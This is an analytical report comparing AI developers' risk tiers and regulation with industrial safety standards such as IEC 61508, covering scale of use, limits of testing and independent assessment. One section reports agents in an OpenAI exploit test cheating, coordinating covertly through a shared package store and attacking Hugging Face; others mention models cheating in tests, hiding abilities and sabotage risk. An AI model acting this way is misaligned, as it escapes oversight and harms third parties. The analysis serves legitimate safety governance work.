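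Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A long-standing Dutch guideline for hazardous plants reduced the permitted frequency especially sharply as the number of deaths rose. It allowed accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years, so accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times rarer. If regulators cared only about the average number of deaths a year, ten times rarer would have been enough. The stricter requirement reflects a judgement that one disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

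An F–N curve for a general-purpose model would put a fatal drug dose at one end and a pandemic at the other. That would improve on S3, which covers both. The curve would be hard to draw, partly because nobody has good frequency estimates for the pandemic and it isn't obvious what counts as one accident. Suppose the same flaw in a model causes one death in each of 100 hospitals during a year. If regulators count 100 separate accidents, each belongs at the mild end of the curve. If they count one accident with 100 deaths, the Dutch guideline would have allowed it only once in 10 million years.

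Counting the deaths as one accident seems fairer when they share a cause that one developer could have removed. Worn parts fail in different cars on different days, but a flawed update to an AI model can reach every user within hours. Cars that receive software updates over the internet have the same problem.

### User numbers and capability thresholds

Developers consider scale of use when they set capability thresholds. Anthropic's threat model for known chemical and biological weapons includes it, for example, but the resulting threshold depends only on the model's ability. If the number of users doubled, the threat would probably grow, but the threshold and safeguards would stay the same.

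The current version of Anthropic's policy contains a partial exception. The first column of its table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the row on sabotage depends on both capability and usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive people. The row applies only if these conditions together make catastrophic sabotage plausible.

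A company could cross this threshold without training a new model. For example, it might let an existing model review code, then run experiments, and finally help judge whether the next model is safe. The model's abilities would be unchanged, but it would have new opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, where they could influence the training of their successors and the evidence about those successors' safety. It may later apply to systems used in governments and other high-stakes settings.

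This usage trigger is narrow because it is based on how deeply an organisation depends on a model, and sets no number of users, conversations or copies. A chatbot that gives medical advice to a billion people wouldn't meet it if the advice couldn't plausibly lead to a global catastrophe. When a system meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to report on it but doesn't promise to reduce how much people rely on it.

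OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's requirements before "large-scale" internal use also take some account of scale, though the levels themselves still depend on ability.

In their 2025 comparison with risk management standards, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers fit the risk assessment to how they expect people to use the model. A developer could do this without changing its thresholds. For example, it could estimate the number of conversations about medicine for each Risk Report and multiply that by the rate of serious errors in tests. Large developers already have much of the data needed for such estimates.

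### Rules that count users

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as assessing and reducing that risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria. Most concern the model itself, including its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The two that concern use are the number of registered end users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission must presume such an impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

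The figure of 10,000 business users is a rough measure of reach, because a bank that offers the model to 20 million customers counts as one user, and so does a bakery that uses it to write a weekly newsletter. Annex XIII gives no corresponding figure for end users. A developer that publishes a model's weights may have no registered users, even if millions of people run the model on their own computers.

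Reach also has a limited role in the law. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Significant reach is one way such a risk can affect the EU market. An explanatory recital adds that thresholds for these capabilities could take into account how many users a model may affect. The Commission would therefore probably need more than user numbers to designate a very popular but mediocre model as posing systemic risk. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an external study on the subject, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

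The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Chinese standards committee TC260 released in September 2025, gives scale a more prominent place. It grades risk by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of application. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European readers, lists five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Unlike a capability tier, this scheme could give the same model a low grade in a small office tool and a higher one in a service with 100 million users.

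According to SESEC, the framework also covers a new category of "derivative" risks from large-scale adoption, including job losses and pressure on energy supplies. These harms hardly exist at the scale of individual conversations, so even very thorough tests of a model would not detect them.

The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt the grading to their own field. Sheehan and Singer find the system rather high-level and a little bureaucratic, but expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. It published a draft for AI applications on 15 July 2026, and China Briefing reports that the consultation is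 unusually long, running until September 2027.

China already has a binding rule that sets user thresholds for services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. It took effect in July, as Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that a provider must carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A companion app that reaches 100,000 monthly active users therefore needs a new assessment even if its model and features haven't changed.

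User numbers are much easier to establish than dangerous capabilities. A regulator can check an account database, while experts may argue for months about whether a model significantly helps a novice. But under any fixed threshold, similar services face different requirements. A provider with 99,000 active users avoids the second assessment, even if each user talks to the companion for five hours a day. Some users may also have been harmed by the time a service reaches 100,000, so the assessment before launch is at least as important.

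### Does scale matter when one attacker is enough?

The case for ignoring user numbers is strongest for catastrophic misuse. A single user who makes a biological weapon could kill more people than all of a model's other faults combined. A model with 1,000 users, one of whom is a capable terrorist, is more dangerous than one with 100 million harmless users. Accordingly, Anthropic's recommendation on known weapons concerns individuals and small teams.

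Attackers also aren't a random sample of a model's users. Someone who wants a weapon will look for weak safeguards and may not care whether the model is popular. If a model gains 10 million users because schools adopt it for homework, the number of attackers may hardly change. Thieves can also steal the weights of a model that has no users.

On the other hand, more users make it more likely that at least one of them is an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10 million would seriously try to make a weapon, and that 1% of those attempts would succeed with the model's help. With 10,000 users, the chance of a successful attempt is about 1 in 100,000. With 100 million users, there would be about ten attempts and roughly a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. With a billion users, the chance would be about 63%. A developer that looked only at the model's ability would treat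 these three cases alike.

Wide release probably helps some attackers more than others. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic training, many of whom would never have obtained a model that required an application and a background check. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team could apply under a false identity or try to steal the weights, so limiting the number of users would offer less protection.

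Judging by the arguments on both sides, who can get access to a model matters more than how many people have it. Once anyone can sign up, an attacker can too, so the developer needs strong safeguards whether it has a million users or a billion. Limiting a model to a few hundred vetted researchers reduces the risk, and developers can reasonably treat such a limit as a safeguard. Low sales don't provide the same protection, because they can rise quickly and attackers can join at any time. The number of conversations is a much better guide to the risk of accidental harm, such as wrong drug doses, than to the risk of attacks.

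### Agents inside the company

A developer may use a model heavily before it has any customers. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including an internal one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August.

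OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for ways to cheat. They discovered other running agents through a shared store of software packages, and one used the store to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over several days. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

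The people who ran Hugging Face's systems were exposed to these agents although they weren't using them. A regulator counting the internal model's customers would have found none. Hours of operation would have been more informative. If 30,000 agents each ran for a day, they would run for 720,000 hours in total, or about 82 years. An event that happens once in ten years of running time could then occur about eight times that day.

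That calculation treats the agents as independent, like cars in a fleet, but Wijk and colleagues found that they reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.

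Scale therefore changed what the agents could do, as well as how often something went wrong. A developer that tests one copy of a model may underestimate what a thousand copies can do if they find a way to communicate. For agents, deployment scale belongs partly in the capability assessment, and developers should test them in groups of about the size they plan to run.

The agents had instructions to break into software, and many had impossible tasks, so the share that joined the attack is weak evidence about agents doing office work. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI systems to analyse the records, and their data lacked some activity. But the investigators had access to the message board and to more than a thousand agents' records, so the main finding about coordination seems solid.

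Anthropic's row on sabotage wouldn't clearly have covered this case, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily, and OpenAI was testing these agents rather than relying on their work. A requirement that applies before large-scale internal use comes closer to covering it, if the developer counts test runs as use. The developer would also have to define "large-scale" in terms of how many agents run, for how long and with what access.

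## What happens at the top of each scale?

SIL 4 is the highest dependability the IEC allows engineers to claim for a single safety system. If a hazard needs more, they have to change the plant, add other kinds of protection or give up the project. The top AI tiers have no upper limit on how dangerous a model can be, and developers have been slow to specify what protection models in those tiers need.

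### Why SIL stops at 4

The failure rates in IEC 61508 fall by a factor of ten with each level, and the scale ends at SIL 4. Under Part 1 of the standard, engineers may not give a single electronic safety system a target below the bottom of the SIL 4 range, which is one failure in 100,000 demands or one dangerous failure in a billion hours. According to a note, simple systems might do better, but these figures are the limit of what is currently achievable for relatively complex ones, such as programmable controllers.

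SIL 4 is meant as a last resort. When the risk assessment calls for it, the IEC tells engineers to reconsider the application first and ask whether they could make the dangerous event less likely or less harmful, or add protection that doesn't depend on electronics. If they still want a SIL 4 function, they must carry out a further quantitative risk assessment that looks for common causes, such as a power cut that starts the dangerous event and also disables the system meant to stop it.

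Industry standards are stricter still. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants such as refineries, calls SIL 4 functions rare and tells companies to avoid them where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and to maintain for the life of the plant. IEC 62061, the standard for machinery, stops at SIL 3 because machines don't normally need more risk reduction. Railways do use SIL 4, as the Copenhagen Metro does for its interlocking. SIL 4 is easier to achieve there because a signalling system can usually stop the trains when it detects a fault in itself.

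### What testing can't show

Even if a complex system did better than the floor, nobody could prove it by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

The basic arithmetic is short. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

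t = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a limit of one failure per billion hours, t is about 3 billion hours.

| Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Where it lies on the SIL scale | Failure-free hours needed | With one system | With 1,000 systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | Upper limit of SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | Upper limit of SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
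| 10⁻⁸ | Upper limit of SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | The floor | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the developers then fixed the fault, they would strictly speaking have a new program and would have to restart the test.

Butler and Finelli argued that testers can't avoid very long tests by running two separately written programs side by side. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should almost never fail together. But that independence is an assumption, and testers would have to watch for joint failures for billions of hours to confirm that they are that rare.

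Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but started from what someone should believe after a successful test. Suppose an engineer begins with no idea of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of a further x hours without one is then

t ÷ (t + x)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the engineer therefore has a 50% chance of another 1,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after such a test must have been nearly as confident before it, for other reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined those other reasons, such as good engineering practice, and found that combining them with test results helps, but not enough to show that a system meets the most extreme requirements.

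Experience in service provides many more hours, but slowly and with passengers exposed to any failures. A fleet of 5,000 identical aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to log 3 billion hours.

The argument also counts against SIL 4, since hardly any developer can collect 300 million failure-free hours before release, so the IEC's floor looks lenient. Software in a SIL 4 function gets its rating mostly because its developers followed the prescribed techniques.

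### When a hazard needs more than SIL 4

Suppose a housing estate is built beside the storage tank, and the operator now tolerates a catastrophic overflow only once in 10 million years. Without protection, the tank would still overfill once in ten years, so the shut-off may fail on at most one in a million demands, which is a tenth of the lowest failure probability on the scale.

The operator could fit two shut-offs, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. But suppose 5% of the failures come from a shared cause, such as a maintenance team that calibrates both sensors wrongly. Both then fail on about 5 in 100,000 demands, roughly 50 times as often as if they were independent. A second shut-off of the same kind is therefore much less useful than a different kind of protection, such as an overflow pipe that leads to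 a safe basin.

Changing the process may be better still. If the operator fills the tank only from a vessel that holds less than the tank's empty space, the tank can't overflow, and the demand on the shut-off nearly disappears. The operator could also store a less flammable liquid or put the tank somewhere else. If none of this brings the risk below the limit at a price the business can afford, the operator shouldn't build the tank.

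No safety integrity level prohibits a design, but engineers can still rule one out if keeping its risk within the limit would require more from the safety system than they are allowed to claim for it.

### Anthropic's undefined levels

Anthropic left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined in 2023, hoping to fill in the details once it had a better idea of what such models could do.

By March 2025, Anthropic had defined very little of ASL-4. It expected to need ASL-4 safeguards for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and at least ASL-4 security for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, though it thought the research threshold might need something stronger. It specified that ASL-4 security would protect a model's weights against theft by states, and planned to add the remaining information "in a future update".

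In the same version, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level's tests in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and the promise would have added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. These reasons have merit, but the new promise is weaker in one respect, because the old one also required the company to think about the next level in advance.

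Anthropic never released the update on ASL-4. In February 2026, it replaced its lists of controls for future levels with a request for strong arguments that the risk is low.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- Its ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had expected the world to see the dangers by the time models reached the higher levels, and to help with safeguards that no company could manage alone.
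- Some of those safeguards might be impossible for one company. It quoted RAND's description of SL5, the top security level for model weights, as "currently not possible".

It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose.

RAND's assessment of SL5 is the closest AI equivalent to SIL 4's lower limit on claimed failure rates, because it marks the strongest protection anyone can currently claim. An engineer who needed to go beyond SIL 4's limit would have to change the design or stop. Anthropic instead turned its stronger security measures into recommendations for the industry because it feared losing the lead to careless competitors. A stolen model would be just as dangerous even if that fear is justified.

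Anthropic's recommendations also include a way to reduce the demand on a safeguard instead of strengthening it, similar to using a supply vessel too small to overfill the tank. A developer has to guard against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If the most capable states joined one, developers would no longer have to treat those states as threats to each other's models, and a lower level of security might be enough. However, an agreement between rival states is much harder to arrange than a smaller supply vessel.

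### How critics read the change

GovAI points out that the old commitment to pause was always weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. GovAI also notes that the old scheme gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold if doing so would trigger enormous costs or a pause.

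GovAI does, however, regret the loss of a signal. A company that stopped work because it couldn't make a model safe would attract attention and might prompt governments to act. If the company instead judged the risk unacceptably high in a Risk Report but justified carrying on, that would probably not have the same effect. The top of the old scale therefore had some value as a warning, even if its contents were blank. GovAI was less worried about the loss than it might have been, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

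The harshest criticism, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, came before the rewrite. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed the frameworks of five developers and wanted each to estimate a project's total risk and require a halt if that risk exceeded the expected benefit. None of the five stated how much risk would be acceptable after all safeguards. The paper also noted that Anthropic had dropped an early promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise seems more useful than many of the more ambitious ones, because a company that can't afford to pause will probably find reasons to continue.

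Collman and colleagues think an honest estimate would show that developers should already have stopped. Readers who put the chance of catastrophe much lower won't accept that conclusion, but they can still accept the point about method, which is that without a stated limit, no result could show that a model is too dangerous to build.

Anthropic can still pause under the rewritten policy. It added in April 2026 that it might pause in situations its commitments don't cover, and its current policy says it "would strongly consider" doing so. It then announced its six-week delay to the release of new advanced models in November. This is some evidence that a company can pause without a rule requiring it to. However, a short release delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a halt in development, and the company decides for itself when to end the delay.

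### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's first framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In 2025, OpenAI kept only High and Critical, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* treats the loss of the lower levels as a drawback, because they had helped readers compare models. It interprets the old Critical level to mean that a company should stop training the model and ideally return to an earlier version.

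The 2025 rule was different, since the halt would last only until OpenAI had specified a standard for the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, observed that the company had not yet specified its response to the Critical thresholds. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing the missing standard, whereas a new standard for the shut-off would not change an engineer's floor.

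OpenAI had to fill the gap in about four weeks. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of every use in which Astra could act as an agent. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that if the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity.

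When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it said the safeguards had to cover the danger that attackers might use the model to break into well-protected systems, and the danger that the model might do so without permission. To test for the second, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack on Hugging Face and added tempting ways to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

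These measures are substantial, and the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, but the requirements don't specify a failure rate. OpenAI's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for serious attacks, and the company judged that they did. Unlike SIL 4, whose floor limits what an engineer can claim, the Critical rating sets no limit on what OpenAI could claim for its safeguards.

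### Independent evidence for the rating

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The best result in April had been Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network, and the institute calls the change since then a rapid advance. The results seem consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating, although an attack through an unplanned way in isn't necessarily one of the new kinds of attack that OpenAI's definition mentions.

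The result deserves some discounting because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching the network and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The models also had their cyber safeguards switched off. That is the right way to test an ability, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards work, which determines whether the model is safe to sell.

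GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. By the same kind of calculation as for the failure-free hours, those 12 successes give 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions. A developer may therefore be able to show in a few days that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that a safeguard almost never fails can take more time than anyone has. Developers will usually have much better evidence that a model belongs in the top tier than that its safeguards are good enough for that tier.

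### Is there anything above Critical?

OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, though models could become much more capable after reaching it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, used challenges based on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" class. A later model that solved every challenge, or even one that could break into almost every military network in the world, would have the same rating as Astra.

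This wouldn't matter much if a Critical rating meant that a developer had to stop. But once a company can release a Critical model, the rating no longer separates the models it can make safe from those it can't. OpenAI seemed to recognise part of the problem in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It described stronger monitoring, alignment and security at every stage of training, but didn't mention a further level.

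Adding a level above Critical could be a mistake, because Critical is already hard to assess and another level would bring another disputed boundary. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its highest research threshold, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize" and which it has redefined repeatedly. In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI were greatly speeding up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

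### A level that means "do not build"

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have accepted, in principle, that they should not build a model if they can't keep its severe risks within limits, but they lack a way to recognise such a model.

Defining the level by ability alone would probably fail. Astra's skill at finding flaws also helps the people who fix them. The same skill would be far more dangerous in a model that ignored its restrictions. A fixed list of forbidden abilities would also go out of date, as OpenAI's rule of halting at Critical did when the first Critical model arrived.

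A better definition would limit how much a developer may claim for its safeguards, as engineers do. Suppose testers make 10,000 serious attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon, and all of them fail. The testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 3,300 attempts would succeed. If real attackers made 1,000 attempts a year, one might still succeed every three or four years.

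That would be an excellent result if the safeguards were blocking help with petty fraud. But if every success led to a pandemic, and society would tolerate one every 10,000 years, the safeguards would have to be about 3,000 times better than the tests had shown. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so random testing overstates how well the safeguards work.

Most successes wouldn't lead to a pandemic, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and luck. Screening of DNA orders and other measures outside the model could supply part of the missing risk reduction, as a separate protection does for the tank. If a gap remained after the developer had counted all of these, the model would be in the "do not build" class, or at least "do not release". Keeping it inside the company would be enough only if nobody could steal it and it wouldn't cause the harm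 by itself.

The figures in such a calculation would be rough, and a developer could choose flattering ones. Even so, the inputs could be wrong by a large factor without closing a 3,000-fold gap. If the gap were only twofold, the calculation would be inconclusive, and the decision would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

A model could also belong in the class because nobody can trust the evidence about it. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, and Collman and colleagues warn that testers may have only a short period in which to detect a dangerous ability before models learn to hide it. Anthropic accepts that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated that research. If testers found that a model regularly behaved better when it noticed a test, its good results, including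 those on safeguards, would be very weak evidence. The developer could then no longer justify calling the model safe, even though it wouldn't know that the model was dangerous.

If the class is to mean "do not build", it has to apply before training, when there is no model to test. Developers would have to forecast from smaller models, and those forecasts can miss abilities that appear only in large ones. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. The example was brief, since OpenAI restarted a large run ten days after describing the hold, but it shows that a developer can delay a large run to gather evidence.

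GovAI's point about incentives applies most strongly here, because this rating would cost a company more than any other. A developer that has spent billions of dollars preparing a training run will be reluctant to conclude that the run shouldn't start. Publishing the limit and the calculation in advance would make them harder to adjust afterwards. Competitors would still be a problem, but that is a reason to apply the rule to every developer rather than to have no rule, since companies can't agree to stop at a limit that none of them has set.

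## Who checks that a level has been reached and met?

Under IEC 61508, an assessor independent of the people who did the work must judge whether, for example, a shut-off meets SIL 3, and higher SILs require more independence. Frontier AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its tier, although in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

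### What an assessor of a safety function does

The storage tank's shut-off needs a *functional safety assessment*, which investigates whether it provides the risk reduction the operator is counting on. The rules are in clause 8 of Part 1. In a late draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997), assessors have access to everyone who worked on the function and to all relevant information and equipment. They must carry out an assessment before the hazard is present, which for the tank means before its first delivery. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. If engineers used software tools to design or assess the function, the assessors should examine those too.

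The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that an audit checks whether staff follow the safety procedures, while an assessment also checks whether the requirements were right. The tank's shut-off could meet its specification and still fail, because the specification assumed one demand in ten years when the tank comes close to overfilling every year. The association lists the demand rate among the topics that specifications often get wrong. It adds that the most serious problems tend to be in areas nobody has addressed, so an assessor needs enough experience to notice what is missing.

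In *Functional safety*, Lundteigen estimates that the check takes one or two people a few days to prepare, then a day or two for the visit and interviews. They spot-check the main documents rather than read everything.

The operator remains responsible for deciding whether the plant opens, but must have the assessor's independent recommendation before making that decision.

### How independence rises with the SIL

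The IEC distinguishes three degrees of independence. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and other resources.

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent person | Enough | Enough in easier cases | Not enough | Not enough |
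| Independent department | More than the minimum | Minimum in harder cases | Enough in easier cases | Not enough |
| Independent organisation | More than the minimum | More than the minimum | Minimum in harder cases | Minimum |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, who can assess a system depends on how hard the case is. A case is harder if the company has little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, the design or its technology is new, or its features aren't standardised. The tank's SIL 3 shut-off is a familiar device, so another department of the operator's company could probably assess it. A frontier model would count as a harder case on almost all of these factors.

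The 1997 draft let a company use a less independent assessor if it explained why. The 2010 edition is stricter, at least as the equipment maker Yokogawa describes it. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* describes the lower degrees of independence as "insufficient" and reserves SIL 4 assessments for independent organisations.

Engineers do the hazard analysis before they assign a SIL, so the SIL can't determine who checks the analysis. IEC therefore has a second table for the early phases, which also covers later ones such as installation and operation. It follows the same pattern as the first but sets the required independence by the consequences of a failure. An independent person is enough if a failure could cause only minor injury, but an independent organisation is required if it could kill very many people. If an overflow could kill several people, at least an independent department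 must check the tank's hazard analysis. So people independent of the work check both the reasoning that leads to the SIL and the equipment that has to meet it.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), by a consultant at the testing and certification company, explains that the scale rises because the process needs better protection against both confirmation bias and technical mistakes when the risk is higher. The consultant finds that companies often discover too late that their assessor isn't independent enough, sometimes because the assessor has become part of the project team.

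A note to clause 8 allows a company's own staff to count as an independent organisation if they are skilled in risk assessment and separate from the main development in management and resources. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces the IEC's guidance, which gives the same answer to the question of whether independence means third-party certification. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government guide for mines that adapts the IEC's table, includes a division or subsidiary in its definition of a "third party". Many companies hire an outside firm anyway. Intertek and Yokogawa both sell assessments, so the organisation under assessment is often the assessor's customer.

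### The car industry's scale

ISO 26262 uses four degrees of independence, which 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* lists in an article on electric parking brakes.

| Degree | Who carries out the check |
| --- | --- |
| I0 | The check is advisable, and if the company does it, someone other than the author should |
| I1 | A different person must do it |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, with a different direct superior, must do it |
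| I3 | Someone from a different department or organisation must do it, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

Higher ASILs generally require higher degrees of independence, and the overall functional safety assessment needs I3 at ASIL D. But ISO requires I3 for the review of the hazard analysis whatever ASIL the analysis assigns. This is sensible because a team that wrongly rated a dangerous fault as ASIL A would otherwise also get a less independent check of that rating.

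### Who decides in frontier AI

| Developer | Who prepares the case | Who decides | When outsiders must take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, or when the company's trust asks |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, though the board can reverse the decision | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available |
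| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Internal teams | The company's own governance bodies | No fixed trigger |

Both the AI company's chief executive and the tank's operator have the last word, but the operator must first obtain a recommendation from someone independent of the work. The chief executive is responsible for developing and selling the model, so their own judgement wouldn't satisfy even the IEC's lowest degree of independence.

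Anthropic considers a report significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. In that case, at least one outside reviewer must see the private version. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each trigger this requirement by judging that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and could object if the public version hid too much.

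The idea is reasonable, but it assumes that competent people will read a report if it is readable. Under Clause 8, a company still needs an assessment even if its documents are clear.

The condition also depends on a model being "highly capable", meaning Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's November disclosure applied this threshold to the company's research as a whole, so a strict reader could argue that no single model is yet highly capable and that outside review is still optional. Anthropic could settle this by tying the requirement to the company's position instead of to a model.

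When a review does take place, the rules for choosing the reviewer are strong:

- The reviewer needs experience with dangerous capabilities and with the ways tests can mislead.
- The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors there can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also can't have close personal ties to its staff.
- The reviewer's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.
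- The trust must approve the choice.

At least one reviewer sees each section, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The timing of this review is weaker than for the tank, whose assessor has to report before the tank is filled. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first and then send it to the board and the trust. Reviewers get it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic usually seeks informal outside feedback earlier, and it hopes to hold the full review earlier too, but for now a reviewer's objections may arrive after the decision.

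Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so it is an audit rather than an assessment in the 61508 Association's sense, and a company that followed every step could pass even if its conclusion was wrong.

Anthropic doesn't defend this arrangement as ideal, and writes that its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

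### Judging the tier and judging the safeguards

The developer itself judges whether a model has reached a tier and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough. A mistake in either judgement can put a dangerous model on the market without adequate protection.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10% chance of missing the fact that a dangerous model has crossed a threshold. If it does notice, it has a 10% chance of wrongly approving weak safeguards. The chance that the model goes out with inadequate protection is

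0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

or 19%. A reviewer who catches half the mistakes about safeguards, but never looks at the tier, reduces this only to 14.5%. A reviewer who catches half of both kinds reduces it to just under 10%.

The real position may be worse, because the same pressures affect both judgements. A company that wants to release a model soon has reason to read an ambiguous capability test as reassuring and to be satisfied with its filters. Developers have sometimes been cautious instead, as Anthropic was when it activated ASL-3 and OpenAI was when it restricted Astra before being sure of its rating. Those decisions count in the companies' favour, but outsiders mostly learn about cautious decisions. If a developer wrongly concluded that a model was below a threshold, outsiders might see no sign of the mistake.

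### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

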